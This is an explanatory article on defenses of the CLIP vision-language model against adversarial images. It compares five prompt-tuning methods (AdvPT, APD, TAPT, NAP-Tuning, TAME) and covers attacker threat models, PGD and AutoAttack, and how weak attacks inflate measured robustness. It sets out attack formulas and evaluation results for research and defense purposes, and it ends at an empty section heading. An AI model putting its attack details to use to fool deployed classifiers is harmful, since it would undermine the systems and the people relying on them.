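# Fudan Vision and Learning Lab's defenses of vision-language models against adversarial images

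## Adversarial images, CLIP and what the attacker is assumed to know

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that relates images to text. One of the best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It can sort photographs into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. Like other image classifiers, CLIP fails on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the model gets them wrong. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, working with Beijing Jiaotong University and other institutions, developed five defenses against such images: AdvPT, APD, TAPT, NAP-Tuning and TAME. All five leave CLIP's own weights (the numbers fixed during its training) unchanged and learn a small set of extra inputs or small added modules.

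How well these defenses work depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about them. A defense that looks strong against an attacker who doesn't know about it can look nearly useless against one who has a copy.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector), and the image and text embeddings lie in the same space. Training pulled the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushed mismatched ones apart. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short text for each candidate class ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog"), and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding.

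Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, the paper that introduced AdvPT, write the probability of class *y* for an image with embedding *e* as

$$p(y\mid e)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(e,w_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(e,w_i)/\tau)}$$

Here *K* is the number of classes, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the text embedding of class *i*, and sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The temperature τ is a small positive number that magnifies differences between similarities. If an image has similarity 0.30 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat", and τ is 0.01, the gap of 0.05 becomes a gap of 5 inside the exponential, and "dog" gets about 148 times the probability of "cat". A small change in the direction of the image embedding is therefore enough to reverse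 a confident answer.

The formula also shows that the text embeddings are the classifier, so changing the wording of the text moves the boundaries between classes even if the image encoder stays the same.

### Adversarial images and the attacks that make them

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image *x* to get *x′ = x + δ*. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows one step up or down on that scale. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on the attack and the budget, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless both are given.

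Undefended CLIP has almost no robust accuracy. In the survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) report that a budget of 1/255 is enough to make its predictions collapse. In their comparison, one common version of CLIP classified 87.4% of clean pet photographs correctly and 1.0% of attacked ones. On a dataset of food pictures, its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 0.7%.

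The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker chooses a loss *J* that measures how badly the model is doing, computes how each pixel affects that loss, and moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises it. If a pixel has strayed outside the budget, the attacker pulls it back, and then the cycle repeats:

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x'_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_t))\big)$$

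The symbol Π stands for the pulling back. PGD-100 takes 100 such steps.

An attack's strength depends partly on the choice of *J*. The attacker can push the image embedding as far as possible from its starting point, which requires only the image encoder, or push it away from the text embedding of the correct class. Zhang and colleagues used the first kind of loss for PGD, with 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255, and undefended CLIP still classified 24.4% of the pet photographs correctly. In *TAPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked the match between image and text with PGD-100 at 1/255, and the same version of CLIP scored 5.0%. The second attack did more damage with a sixteenth of the perturbation limit, probably because its loss targeted the classification directly, although it also used more steps.

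AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that need no hand-tuning, and it is meant to be a harder test than PGD alone. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the four as two forms of PGD with different losses; FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class; and the Square Attack, which uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four attacks.

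### From adversarial training to prompt tuning

The most effective general defense is adversarial training: attack the model while training it, and train it on the results. Formally, the trainer looks for weights θ that minimize the loss on the worst image the attacker can find,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The extra computation comes from the inner maximum, which requires an attack at every training step. If that attack is PGD with ten steps, the trainer runs the whole network forward and backward ten extra times before each weight update. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary training of large VLMs can already cost millions of dollars.

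Fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial images takes less compute, but the model loses much of its accuracy on clean images. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, an early method of this kind called TeCoA raised CLIP's robust accuracy on food pictures from 0.7% to 13.9%, while clean accuracy dropped from 83.9% to 30.0%. A gentler method, FARE, kept 55.3% clean accuracy and reached 11.7% robust accuracy. Both are poor choices for anyone who mostly receives unaltered photographs.

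Prompt tuning offered a way to avoid both problems. Prompt tuning for CLIP followed CoOp, which replaces the hand-written words "a photo of a" with learned context vectors. The input for class *i* becomes [*v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, …, *v<sub>M</sub>*, *c<sub>i</sub>*], where *c<sub>i</sub>* represents the class name and the *v*'s need not correspond to any word. Training adjusts only the *v*'s and leaves both encoders frozen. With 32 vectors of 512 numbers each, there are about 16,000 values to learn, compared with roughly 150 million weights in a mid-sized CLIP.

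CoOp was designed to improve accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues kept its method of learning prompt vectors but trained the vectors on adversarial images, an approach generally called adversarial prompt tuning. Learning fewer values does not by itself remove the computation needed for the inner attack, because a method that makes new adversarial images at every training step still has to run the image encoder forward and backward for each one.

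### Three kinds of attacker

Researchers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has the model's weights. For a defended model the term is ambiguous, because "the model" may or may not include the defense, and at least three different attackers fit the description.

**The encoder-only attacker** has CLIP's encoders, which anyone can download, but knows nothing about the defense. In the AdvPT paper, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the attacker full knowledge of both encoders but no "knowledge of prompt tuning". *NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later described that attacker as having only the image encoder. The PGD attack in the 2023 paper does use only the image encoder, but the paper grants the attacker both. The assumption could hold in practice, since a company might build a product on the public CLIP and keep its prompts private. An outsider would then have to attack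 the public version and hope that the images also fool the product.

**The prompt-aware attacker** also has the learned prompts, and so can compute the loss of the defended model itself:

$$x_{adv}=\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(\cos(f_I(x'),f_T(\mathbf{T})),\,y\big)\quad\text{s.t. } \|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon$$

Here *f<sub>I</sub>* and *f<sub>T</sub>* are the two encoders, **T** is the set of class prompts, including any learned vectors, and the loss is the cross-entropy for the correct class *y*. Zhang and colleagues adopted this stronger attacker for NAP-Tuning. In *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (APD), Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) also generated their attacks against the prompted model and dismissed AdvPT's static defense as "easily bypassed".

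The **procedure-aware attacker** matters for test-time defenses, which adjust something for each incoming image. TAPT and TAME tune their prompts afresh for every image, so someone who has stolen the starting prompts still lacks the final ones. A procedure-aware attacker knows how the adjustment works, simulates it, and searches for an image that the model will misclassify after the adjustment. This is laborious because each step of the attack has to run the defense, including its random image crops. Wang and colleagues give their attacker the model's architecture and parameters and let it alter images before inference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same wording in *TAME*. Neither description explicitly has the attacker take the adjustment into account.

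An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense in use. A prompt-aware attacker is fully adaptive against prompts that stay fixed after training, but only a procedure-aware attacker is fully adaptive against a test-time defense. Security researchers usually prefer to test against the best-informed attacker, because details of a defense can leak and because a defense that survives a well-informed attacker will also survive an uninformed one, while one that survives an uninformed attacker may not survive a well-informed one.

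### How a weak test inflates robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of images on which an attack failed. A model is robust on an image only if no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but an attack can also fail because it did not find one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robustness, and a weak attack makes it too high.

An attack that ignores the defense can fail to cross the defended model's class boundaries. PGD on undefended CLIP moves the image embedding across that model's boundaries, and nothing drives it further. Learned prompts move the text embeddings, which shifts the boundaries. The altered image may now lie on the correct side of the new boundary, even though a slightly different perturbation of the same size would have crossed it. The test then measures how poorly the attacker's images transfer between models.

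Before anyone defended CLIP with prompts, adaptive attacks had already broken several early defenses that scored well because they obfuscated gradients. These defenses made the gradient random, vanishingly small or impossible to compute, so PGD could not follow it. While at Deakin University in Australia, Xingjun Ma, who later co-authored all five Fudan defenses, worked with colleagues to describe a subtler failure, in which the attacker can compute the gradient but it points in the wrong direction.

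Their argument starts from the margin loss, *z<sub>max</sub> − z<sub>y</sub>*, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The attack succeeds when this is positive. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the wrong class's score and one that lowers the correct class's score, and the larger part can overwhelm the smaller. In their toy example, the attacker may move an input from 0 to anywhere between −2 and +2. Moving right lowers the correct class's score quickly and the wrong class's score more slowly, so a gradient attack moves right to +2. The correct class still scores higher there, so the attack fails, although it would have succeeded at −2.

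To get around these "imbalanced gradients" they built an attack that spends its first 20 steps on one of the two parts alone, alternating between them over several restarts, and the remaining 80 steps on the full margin. They ran it on 17 defenses, all variants of adversarial training, using small photographs in ten classes and a budget of 8/255. Six of the defenses lost more than two percentage points compared with the best existing single attack. Set against plain PGD, some of the losses were enormous, as these figures for robust accuracy show:

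| Defense | PGD | Ma and colleagues' attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Robust WideResNet | 64.98% | 62.91% | 62.54% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

Adversarial interpolation had the best PGD score of all 17 defenses but came fifteenth under AutoAttack, well below the standard adversarial training it was supposed to improve on. Ma and colleagues traced part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that discourages overconfident predictions. When they added it to an undefended network, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 10.86% under PGD but stayed at 0% under their own attack.

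AutoAttack would have caught these cases, since its results are within half a point of those from their own combined attack on every defense. But AutoAttack attacks whatever model the tester gives it. If that model is CLIP without the learned prompts, all four of its attacks are encoder-only, and a good score shows only that the defended model differs from the undefended one. The 17 defenses that Ma and colleagues tested, four of which are in the table, were at least tested against attackers who had the complete defended model.

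### The group and its five methods

Yu-Gang Jiang created the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory, which works mainly on computer vision and whose fields include trustworthy machine learning. Jiang has been a professor since 2011 and vice president since December 2023, according to Fudan University's profile, *姜育刚 JIANG, Yugang*. Xingjun Ma is an associate professor at Fudan and a member of the laboratory, according to Ma's homepage, *mind and universe in Atlantean language*. Only Ma and Xin Wang, the first author of TAPT and TAME, worked on all five defenses. Jiang co-authored all except TAPT, and Jiaming Zhang, the first author of AdvPT and NAP-Tuning, co-authored all except APD.

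Crediting all five methods to the laboratory is a simplification. The APD, TAPT and NAP-Tuning papers list their Fudan researchers under the Shanghai Key Lab of Intelligent Information Processing, in Fudan's School of Computer Science. The Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory's publication list includes AdvPT, NAP-Tuning and the imbalanced-gradients paper, but its entries for 2024 to 2026 do not include APD, TAPT or TAME. AdvPT was joint work with Beijing Jiaotong University. Zhang belonged to that university and did the work as an intern at Fudan, and Jitao Sang, also of Beijing Jiaotong, was co-corresponding author with Ma. By the time of TAPT, Zhang was affiliated with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

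Each year below is when the paper first appeared. The conference or journal follows in brackets, as Wang and colleagues list it in the TAME paper.

- **2023, AdvPT:** learned text prompts, fitted to adversarial images (ECCV 2024).
- **2024, APD:** prompts in both encoders, trained with guidance from a second CLIP that receives only clean images (ICASSP 2026).
- **2024, TAPT:** prompts tuned afresh for each incoming image (CVPR 2025).
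- **2025, NAP-Tuning:** prompts in both encoders, plus small networks that correct distorted features (IEEE TPAMI, 2026).
- **May 2026, TAME:** a successor to TAPT that blends several prompts for each image (submitted to the IEEE).

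## Adversarial Prompt Tuning: defending images by changing the text

AdvPT, the earliest of the five defenses, changes the class texts so that even after an attack moves the embedding of a cat photograph, it is still closest to the embedding of the text for "cat". It leaves the image and the image encoder unchanged.

### How AdvPT learns its text

Ordinary adversarial training needs new adversarial images at every step because the network keeps changing. AdvPT's image encoder never changes, so Zhang and colleagues attacked each training image once and reused the results. Their procedure runs as follows:

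1. Attack every training image with ten steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack pushes the image embedding away from its starting point and takes no account of the text.
2. Pass the altered images through the image encoder and store their embeddings in an "adversarial embedding bank".
3. Set the image encoder aside for the rest of training.
4. Place the same 32 learnable vectors in front of every class name, and adjust them to make each stored embedding more similar to the text of its own class than to any other.

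The last step minimizes the usual classification loss,

$$\min_{V}\ -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(e'_i,w_{y_i}(V))/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(e'_i,w_k(V))/\tau)}$$

Here *e′<sub>i</sub>* is the stored embedding of training image *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its class, and *w<sub>k</sub>(V)* is the text embedding of class *k* given the learned vectors *V*. Unlike the adversarial training formula, this one has no inner maximum, because the stored embeddings stay the same when *V* changes. This saves most of the computation, but it also means that training never tests *V* against an attack aimed at *V*.

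On a dataset of pet photographs, AdvPT took at most a tenth of the time of adversarial training with ten-step PGD, including the time to build the bank. Zhang and colleagues also report an overall advantage of more than 100 times, but they seem to have multiplied the saving in time by a tenfold advantage in performance. In the later NAP-Tuning paper, they measured a smaller difference in training time. AdvPT took 34 minutes on the pet photographs, while TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP itself, took 123 minutes for the same number of passes through the data.

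The learned vectors don't amount to readable instructions. For the pet photographs, the nearest words in CLIP's vocabulary included "stores", "sun" and "amore".

### Results against an attacker who ignores the new text

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPT on eight datasets, including flowers, pets, satellite images, and ImageNet's thousand categories. In the main test, an encoder-only attacker used PGD-40 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the limit in training. On ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP, AdvPT raised robust accuracy from 6.6% to 19.9% on ImageNet and from 6.4% to 37.4% on flowers. On the other six datasets, it rose by 17.5 to 33.2 percentage points. On the larger ViT-L/14, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 28.5% to 42.9%.

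Hand-written prompts use no training images, so the gain might have come simply from the extra data. To check, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on image embeddings, using clean photographs. These are the averages for ViT-B/16 over the seven datasets in that check, which left out ImageNet:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
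| Hand-written prompts | 66.9% | 14.6% |
| Linear probe | 86.9% | 7.5% |
| AdvPT | 78.1% | 39.4% |

The probe was the most accurate of the three on clean images but the least accurate under attack. Labeled data alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and fitting the text to attacked embeddings helps against this attacker.

AutoAttack, which targeted the match between image and text, was harder to withstand. Undefended CLIP fell to 0.0%, while AdvPT scored between 3.3% and 29.5% across the eight datasets and two versions of CLIP. AdvPT's better results under PGD may be partly due to the PGD attack in the main test using the same loss as the attack that filled the bank.

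AdvPT also combines well with defenses that clean up the image first. DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to remove the perturbation, scored 56.6% on ImageNet under PGD by itself and 61.1% with AdvPT. Randomly resizing the image scored 53.3% by itself and 61.6% with AdvPT. On flowers, adding AdvPT to resizing raised accuracy from 60.1% to 87.5%, but AdvPT also raises accuracy on unperturbed flower images by 16 points, so part of that gain comes from better flower recognition.

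Randomly resizing images protected against this attack far better than AdvPT's 32 trained vectors did (53.3% versus 19.9% on ImageNet), which suggests that the perturbations were fragile to begin with.

### Clean accuracy depends on the baseline

Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, but AdvPT looks like an exception. Compared with hand-written prompts on ViT-B/16, it raised clean accuracy from 66.1% to 69.1% on ImageNet and from 44.4% to 67.9% on a dataset of textures. Of the eight datasets, accuracy fell only on the food pictures, from 86.1% to 84.4%.

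But AdvPT differs from hand-written prompts in two ways. It learns from labeled examples of the classes in the test, which should raise its accuracy on clean images, and it trains on attacked versions of those examples, which should lower it. CoOp, on which AdvPT builds, also learns from labeled examples but trains on clean images, so comparing the two isolates the effect of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found that AdvPT was much more robust than CoOp under their attack and slightly less accurate on clean images, with a smaller gap in clean accuracy on ViT-L/14. They described this as a trade-off between generalization and robustness.

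CoOp is the fairer baseline for most users. Anyone who can train AdvPT has labeled images and could train CoOp on them instead, so choosing AdvPT means giving up CoOp's accuracy. The linear probe reaches 86.9% clean accuracy with the same labels, although it learns separate weights for each class rather than one set of vectors shared by all classes.

### What happens when the attacker responds

The case for AdvPT rests on three premises:

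- Attacks move image embeddings in ways that training can learn.
- New text can shift the class boundaries so that the moved embeddings fall on the correct side again.
- Later attacks will resemble the stored ones.

The 2023 results support the first two premises, since text fitted to one set of attacked images also worked on attacked images outside that set. The premise about later attacks holds only while the attacker doesn't adapt to the new text, as a prompt-aware attacker does by targeting it.

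As an example with invented numbers, suppose an image embedding has two coordinates, *x* = (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), and the text supplies two weights, *w* = (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>). The model answers "cat" if the score *w·x* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A clean photograph of a cat has the embedding (1, 0.2). An attack can shift the first coordinate by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 2.

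With the original text, *w* = (1, 1), the clean cat scores 1.2. The attacker lowers both coordinates as far as possible, to (0.5, −1.8), and the score drops to −1.3. AdvPT would store that point and fit new text to it. One solution is *w* = (1, −0.5), which gives the stored point a score of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. A low second coordinate now raises the cat score. An attacker who knows this still lowers the first coordinate but raises the second, to (0.5, 2.2), and the score is 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6.

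| Text | Clean cat | Stored attack | Worst fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), original | 1.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| (1, −0.5), fitted to the stored attack | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| (1, 0), ignores the second coordinate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The text (1, 0) survives both attacks because it ignores the coordinate that the attacker can move most. Training on fresh attacks would push the text in that direction. For any *w*, the worst score that the attacker can force is

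$$w\cdot x-0.5\,|w_1|-2\,|w_2|$$

so relying on the second coordinate carries a heavy penalty. On the stored attack alone, (1, −0.5) looks like the best of the three.

Fresh attacks can't help if no good text exists. Suppose a dog is at (−1, −0.2) and the attack can shift the first coordinate by up to 1.2. The text (1, 0) then gives the attacked cat a score of −0.2, and no other text does better. The attacker can even move the cat and the dog to the same point, such as (0.1, 0), where any text gives both the same answer. Only a change to the image or the image encoder can then separate them.

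### Retests with the learned text in the attacker's hands

For the NAP-Tuning paper, Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPT again and let the attacker use the learned prompts. They cut the perturbation limit to 1/255, a sixteenth of the earlier figure, and used PGD-100 and AutoAttack on 11 datasets. They also ran M-Attack, a black-box attack (one that doesn't need the target's weights), at 8/255. The averages were as follows, with ViT-B/32 being a version of CLIP that divides images into coarser patches:

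| Test | Undefended, ViT-B/16 | AdvPT, ViT-B/16 | Undefended, ViT-B/32 | AdvPT, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.3% | 73.9% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| PGD-100 | 6.0% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| M-Attack | 25.4% | 31.1% | 22.5% | 27.6% |

AdvPT gives no protection against an attacker who has the prompts. On ViT-B/16, it did slightly worse than undefended CLIP under PGD. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 1.5%, compared with 19.9% in the original test, even though the original test allowed perturbations 16 times as large.

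AdvPT does keep its clean accuracy, which was the highest of all the methods in the retest, and a gain of 5 or 6 points under M-Attack. That gain is smaller than the gain in clean accuracy, so it may come more from better recognition than from resistance to the attack. On ViT-B/16, accuracy under M-Attack even fell on 3 of the 11 datasets, including satellite images, where it dropped from 16.8% to 8.8%.

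So little protection remained because attacks moved the image features almost as far with AdvPT as without it. In the NAP-Tuning paper, Zhang and colleagues measured an average distance of 8.67 for undefended CLIP and 8.63 for AdvPT, as one would expect, since AdvPT does not change the image encoder.

They don't specify whether they retrained AdvPT for the retest on a stored bank again or on fresh attacks. Their general settings call for five-step PGD at 1/255 over 90 passes through the training data. AdvPT's training time of 34 minutes suggests it used a bank, since fresh attacks would have required much of the same work as the methods with prompts in the image encoder, which took at least 91 minutes. If so, one could object that the retest showed only the weakness of training on a bank, and that text prompts trained on fresh attacks would have held up.

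The APD paper largely answers that objection. Luo and colleagues trained their text-only prompts on fresh attacks, yet accuracy on ViT-B/16 averaged only 3.86% under PGD-100 at 1/255 and was near zero on many datasets under AutoAttack. Increasing the training set from 4 to 64 images per class barely helped. Replacing the bank with fresh attacks would therefore probably not have made AdvPT robust on this model, where the problem seems to be the overlapping cat and dog more than badly chosen text.

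On ViT-L/14, the same kind of prompts averaged 38.03%, so text-only prompts are of some use on at least one encoder. It is hard to tell how much of that robustness the prompts added, because Luo and colleagues report no figure for undefended ViT-L/14.

Both retests come from papers that share authors with AdvPT and promote a successor to it. The authors had a reason to make the new methods look good by comparison, but no obvious reason to make their own earlier method look worse than no defense at all.

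### How other groups received AdvPT

Other researchers have adopted the idea of learning text from adversarial images more than AdvPT itself. Li, Guan and colleagues at King's College London and Imperial College London took a similar approach in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024). They found that the choice of text affects how well both attacks and defenses work, but a bank of stored attacks doesn't account for the effect on attacks. Their method, APT, also learns text vectors and keeps CLIP's weights frozen, but it generates new attacks against the current text during training.

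Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, provide an outside measurement of AdvPT. They started from a ViT-B/32 that TeCoA had already hardened against attack, gave the attacker the learned prompts and allowed perturbations of 4/255. They also changed AdvPT's settings to match APT's, so their figures describe an adapted version of it:

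| Text | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 33.07% | 10.40% | 9.50% |
| AdvPT | 58.75% | 15.30% | 13.56% |
| APT | 54.88% | 23.69% | 19.58% |

AdvPT beats hand-written text here even against an informed attacker, but its clean accuracy rose much more than its robust accuracy. Dividing each PGD average by the clean average gives 31% for hand-written text, 26% for AdvPT and 43% for APT. By this rough measure, AdvPT made the model better at recognizing the classes but no harder to fool, while APT improved both. Fresh attacks seem to help once the image encoder is already fairly robust, which fits the illustration, where good text exists if attacks can't move embeddings very far.

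Two other groups learned prompts for the image encoder as well as the text. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, argued that fixed, hand-written text contains no hints about the attack, which is also the reasoning behind AdvPT. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, said that prompts in the text encoder alone are insufficient under attack.

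More recent papers mostly cite AdvPT as a source of the idea. Fu and Zhang's 2026 survey gives it one sentence and omits it from the experimental comparison. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) credits AdvPT and APT with showing that prompts trained on adversarial examples can improve robustness, but its main experiments include APT but not AdvPT. The credit is historically fair, but it doesn't show that AdvPT withstands an informed attacker.

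Chen and colleagues also found a weakness in text trained on fresh attacks when they trained APT on some of the classes in each of 11 datasets and attacked it at 4/255. Its robust accuracy averaged 27.40% on the classes it had trained on and 10.96% on the rest. TeCoA, without any learned prompts, scored 16.14% on those remaining classes, so the learned text had made the model easier to fool there. They attribute this to the prompts learning to undo perturbation patterns that the attack produces on the training classes but that don't carry over to new classes.

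## Defenses inside the image encoder: APD and NAP-Tuning

APD and NAP-Tuning add learned vectors to the image encoder as well as the text encoder, so that training can change the embeddings of attacked images. Changing only the text can't separate a cat image from a dog image once an attack has moved their embeddings to the same point.

The image encoder of ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a vector called a token. The tokens pass through 12 layers, which mix information between them. Visual prompts are extra tokens that join the others:

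$$h^{(l)}=\mathrm{Layer}^{(l)}\big([V^{(l)},\,h^{(l-1)}]\big)$$

Here *h*<sup>(*l*−1)</sup> denotes the tokens output by layer *l*−1, and *V*<sup>(*l*)</sup> the learned prompts for layer *l*. The image embedding now depends on the prompts, so a bank of stored embeddings like AdvPT's would go out of date at every training step. Both methods attack the current version of the model instead. Zhang and colleagues measured training times on the pet photographs of 95 minutes for APD and 99 for NAP-Tuning, nearly three times as long as for AdvPT.

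An early version of the APD paper shows how much the location of the prompts matters. Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of prompts on 16 labeled images per class from each of eight datasets, using fresh three-step PGD attacks. They also ran FAP, the few-shot method of Zhou and colleagues, which has prompts in both encoders and an extra loss that keeps the match between image and text consistent under attack. These are the averages for ViT-B/16 at a budget of 1/255:

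| Defense | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts only | 77.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Visual prompts only | 74.0% | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| Prompts in both encoders | 72.3% | 43.9% | 40.1% |
| FAP | 73.4% | 44.7% | 41.3% |
| APD | 75.7% | 47.5% | 42.9% |

Visual prompts account for nearly all of the robustness. Text prompts add about three points under PGD, and APD's own training method adds another three or four.

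### APD: learning from a teacher that never sees an attack

APD uses distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Earlier work on robust distillation mostly used a teacher that was already robust. In APD, both models start as the same ordinary CLIP, each with its own prompts in both encoders. The teacher receives only clean images, and the student receives attacked versions of them.

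Let *T*(*x*) be the teacher's output for a clean image and *S*(*x′*) the student's output for the attacked version. Training adjusts the student's prompts *P<sub>S</sub>* and the teacher's prompts *P<sub>T</sub>* together:

$$\min_{P_S}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),T(x)\big)$$

$$\min_{P_T}\ \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(T(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x),S(x')\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The first loss pulls the student's answer on the attacked image toward the teacher's answer on the clean one. The teacher's answer carries more information than a single label because it might assign 80% to "cat" and 15% to "lynx".

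The second loss makes the teacher accurate on clean images but also draws it toward answers the student can match. The weight β controls this feedback. Robustness peaked at β = 0.2, while clean accuracy fell steadily as β rose. The feedback seems to matter, because a teacher that Luo and colleagues tuned in advance and then kept fixed gave only a slight improvement over no teacher.

On ViT-B/16, APD was 2.8 points more robust than FAP under PGD-100 and 2.3 points more accurate on clean images. On ViT-L/14, it reached 82.2% clean and 73.1% robust accuracy, compared with 79.1% and 69.5% for prompts trained in both encoders without a teacher. The choice of encoder made a larger difference than the choice of training method.

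Luo and colleagues also tried two attacks that used a stolen copy of the teacher. APD scored 48.2% and 47.4% under these, close to its 47.5% under ordinary PGD. They call these attacks adaptive, but the student is the model in use, and ordinary PGD already had full access to it. Following the teacher's gradients as well mostly diverted the attack from the student. AutoAttack was the harder test, lowering APD's score to 42.9%.

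### NAP-Tuning: correcting the features on the way through

Zhang and colleagues argue that prompts alone have too little capacity to undo the damage from an attack. NAP-Tuning places prompts at all 12 layers of both encoders and adds small networks called TokenRefiners. Each is a two-layer network with a residual connection, meaning that it adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

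$$\tilde z=z+\Phi(z)$$

If an attack has moved a token from *z* to *z* + Δ, the ideal correction is −Δ. For a clean image it is zero, which the network can learn to produce.

Training combines a loss on clean images with a loss on fresh five-step PGD attacks:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{clean}+\alpha(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{adv},\qquad \alpha(t)=\frac{5}{1+\exp\!\big(-10(t/T-0.5)\big)}$$

Here *t* counts passes through the training data and *T* is the total, 90. The weight on attacked images rises from about 0.03 at the start to 2.5 halfway through and 4.97 at the end, so the model learns to recognize the classes first and to resist attacks later.

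The corrections reduce how far attacks move the image features. The average distance was 1.96 with NAP-Tuning, compared with 3.58 for FAP, 5.01 for APD and 8.67 for undefended CLIP. Refiners in the image encoder produced most of the benefit, but refiners in the text encoder also helped, even though the attacks did not target the text. The evidence is less consistent on how essential the refiners are. In one experiment, the model trained successfully without them but was less robust, while in another, removing them made training collapse to near-random accuracy.

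In the main test on ViT-B/16 at 1/255, NAP-Tuning's accuracy over 11 datasets averaged 49.9% under PGD-100 and 48.9% under AutoAttack. The best competing method scored 16.6% under AutoAttack. NAP-Tuning's average clean accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 65.3% for undefended CLIP.

### What the averages hide

The rise in clean accuracy comes from specialized datasets for which CLIP had the most to learn from labeled examples. On familiar subjects, NAP-Tuning made CLIP worse:

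| Dataset | Undefended, clean | NAP-Tuning, clean | NAP-Tuning, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 48.3% | 83.0% | 44.4% |
| Aircraft | 24.7% | 56.3% | 34.1% |
| Flowers | 70.7% | 96.1% | 86.2% |
| Pets | 89.1% | 82.4% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 57.6% | 28.3% |
| Food | 85.8% | 60.6% | 28.3% |

A food-recognition service that adopted NAP-Tuning would misclassify 39% of ordinary photographs instead of 14%, and an attacker could still fool it on most images. The method also needs a fair number of labeled images. With one training image per class, clean accuracy averaged 40.6%, far below that of CLIP without any tuning, and robust accuracy averaged 14.1%.

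Protection fades quickly when the attacker may change pixels by more than the training attacks did. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions with different budgets, apparently on the flowers, since the clean accuracy of the first version matches:

| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 96.1% | 86.5% | 67.0% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
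| 2/255 | 94.2% | 87.2% | 75.3% | 38.1% | 1.3% |
| 4/255 | 87.5% | 79.2% | 75.7% | 55.9% | 11.8% |

Training at 2/255 seems worthwhile, since it lowers clean accuracy by two points and more than doubles robust accuracy at 4/255. None of the versions offers much protection at 8/255.

The standard version scores 0.1% under the white-box attack at 8/255, but 76.5% on flowers under the black-box M-Attack at the same budget. Zhang and colleagues say that the white-box attacker has both encoders and the text prompts, but don't mention the visual prompts or TokenRefiners. An attack that ignored those parts would probably have failed more often at 8/255, so the attacker most likely had the complete model.

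### How much of the 32-point lead is real

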